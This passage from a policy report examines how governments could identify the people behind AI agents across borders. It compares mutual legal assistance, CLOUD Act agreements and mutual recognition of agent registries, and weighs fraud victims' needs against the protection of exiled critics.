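where *D* is the time until the clinic discovers the fraud and *T* the time until a preservation request reaches the host. If the clinic takes two weeks and the request one, the host needs to keep its logs for only three weeks. Without a preservation request, *T* would be the whole ten months in a case that relied on mutual legal assistance. All four countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to run a contact point around the clock for urgent requests like this. It might be the most useful piece of international law in the whole case.

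The clinic has fewer options if it sues without police help, because mutual legal assistance and CLOUD Act agreements are for criminal cases. But a US law lets people involved in foreign lawsuits ask an American court for evidence, and foreigners have used it to identify anonymous posters on American websites. The clinic could use it to seek evidence from the cloud host, but the lawyers might cost a large part of $80,000.

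Once the police have the name, Brazilian prosecutors would have to bring the case, because Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing native-born citizens. The clinic could also seek compensation in Brazil. Even if the trace were accurate and quick, the clinic might wait years for any money, and its best chance of recovering the $80,000 was probably to call its bank on the first day.

### Recognising another country's registry

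Governments could also agree to recognise each other's registries. An Australian website would then accept an agent's credential whether the German or the Australian registry had signed it. EU countries already recognise many of each other's electronic identity systems for public services, and drivers can take their cars across borders without getting new number plates.

Recognising a credential establishes that it is valid, but does not give anyone the right to open the record behind it. Governments would have to grant that right separately, as EU countries did for cars when they let each other's authorities look up the registered keeper of a foreign vehicle caught speeding. An agreement on agents might require a recognised registry to answer an order from any country in the agreement within ten days. The EU set the same deadline, shortened to eight hours in emergencies, for its new electronic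 evidence orders, which are due to apply from August 2026. Authorities can use these orders to obtain a user's identity alone, but only those in participating EU countries can issue them, so the Australian police could not.

No such agreement exists for agents, so nobody knows how long disclosure under one would take. SESEC notes that there is no international consensus on how to manage agents' identities.

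| Procedure | Typical delay | Main weakness for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | About ten months to the United States in 2013 | Logs may be gone, and small cases may not be worth the work |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Weeks or days, by official expectation | Few countries, serious crimes only, uncertain coverage of registries |
| Recognition of registries | Unknown | Disclosure needs separate rules |

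Even allies disagree about direct access. In November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act, according to a memo described in EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). France and the EU were considering protections against foreign legal demands. This dispute could affect a German registry that kept its records on an American company's servers.

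### When the government is the one to fear

The review that slows mutual legal assistance can also protect people. Suppose a journalist exiled in Berlin uses an agent to publish a list of houses owned by a minister of the journalist's home country. That country treats the publication as a crime and asks Germany for the journalist's name, which a German registry holds. German officials can refuse because publishing the list is not a crime in Germany, or because the case is political. If the registry had to answer foreign police directly, its own lawyers might be the only people to review the request.

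The CLOUD Act deals with this by letting the United States sign agreements only with governments that meet certain standards on rights and the rule of law, and by barring those governments from using their orders to infringe freedom of speech. This protects critics better than a treaty open to every country, but it leaves most countries out. The UN's cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is open to all countries and would have members help each other obtain electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member may, but need not, refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone's political opinions.

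Treaties don't help if a government can threaten the registry's staff. India's traceability rules also require large services to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can face prosecution. A registry with an employee in the minister's country could come under the same pressure, whatever German law permits.

The operator could reduce this danger by keeping no staff there who can open records. It could also split the decryption key among holders in several countries, so that no single government could compel enough of them to open a record. The clinic's case would be slower, because holders in at least two or three countries would have to accept the Australian order. For fraud, that delay may be acceptable. In an emergency, the registry could still suspend the agent's credential before the identity is revealed.

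### Twenty registries and one agent

If countries don't recognise each other's registries, an agent that works in 20 of them may need 20 identifiers. Foreign agents in China may soon need a Chinese code. Services in other countries might be unable to read that code, and would then treat the agent as if it had none. SESEC expects China to let its protocols mature at home before proposing them to international standards bodies.

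Each extra registry is another place from which somebody could steal the deployer's name. With a 1% chance of a breach per registry per year, and independent breaches, the chance that at least one of 20 leaks it in a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A single registry that all 20 countries recognised would have a 1% chance of being breached, though a breach would expose far more people at once. If the countries instead kept 20 registries but each deployer had to join only one, a deployer's risk would still be 1%, but the countries would need a way to send orders to each other. Separate agreements between every pair would require 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 treaties, so a single agreement for all of them would be much more practical.

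Providers would also respond to conflicting rules. They might collect from every customer whatever the strictest country demanded, much as manufacturers in the 1990s sold their exportable encryption at home. They might adjust the product for each country, as Apple did, or leave a country, as WhatsApp threatened to. Adjusting by country is harder for agents, because one job can involve services in five countries and the deployer may not know in advance which countries those are.

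According to a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, a government directive restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had no practical way to sort users by nationality and could comply only by disabling both models worldwide. It later changed its privacy terms so that it could ask for proof of identity. A rule meant only to exclude some people from using an agent can thus become a reason to collect everyone's name.

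### What governments would have to agree on

The most important question is which country's order can open a record. The country where the harm happened has the best claim to issue the order, since the victim and much of the evidence are there. The registry's country could have a fixed period, perhaps ten days, to object. The deployer's government should normally learn of the order too, unless a judge finds that telling it would endanger the deployer or the investigation. Apple's negotiations over whom it could brief are a good reason to write these rules down beforehand.

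The members would also need a common list of offences serious enough to justify unmasking. They could easily agree to include fraud and hacking, but defamation, blasphemy and insulting officials would be harder to agree on. If the treaty let each member decide on these, one of them would soon make a request like the one for the exiled journalist. For disputes between private parties, the members could allow a court in the registry's country to decide on a short written application. Otherwise the agreement would not help a victim whose local police had no time for the case.

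A 2022 protocol to the Budapest Convention would let investigators in one member country ask a company in another directly for a customer's identity, or ask a domain registrar who bought a web address. Governments could extend it to agent registries more easily than they could negotiate a new treaty. Disclosure would also need to oblige the deployer's country to prosecute, extradite or enforce a judgment. In the Medicare case, Australia had the name before it had any agreement on what should happen next.

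China and Russia don't belong to the convention, so an agreement among its members would not compel registries in either country to answer orders. Members could tell their services to stop accepting identifiers from registries that ignored valid orders. This would put some pressure on those registries, but it would also block the agents of every honest deployer who was legally required to register there.
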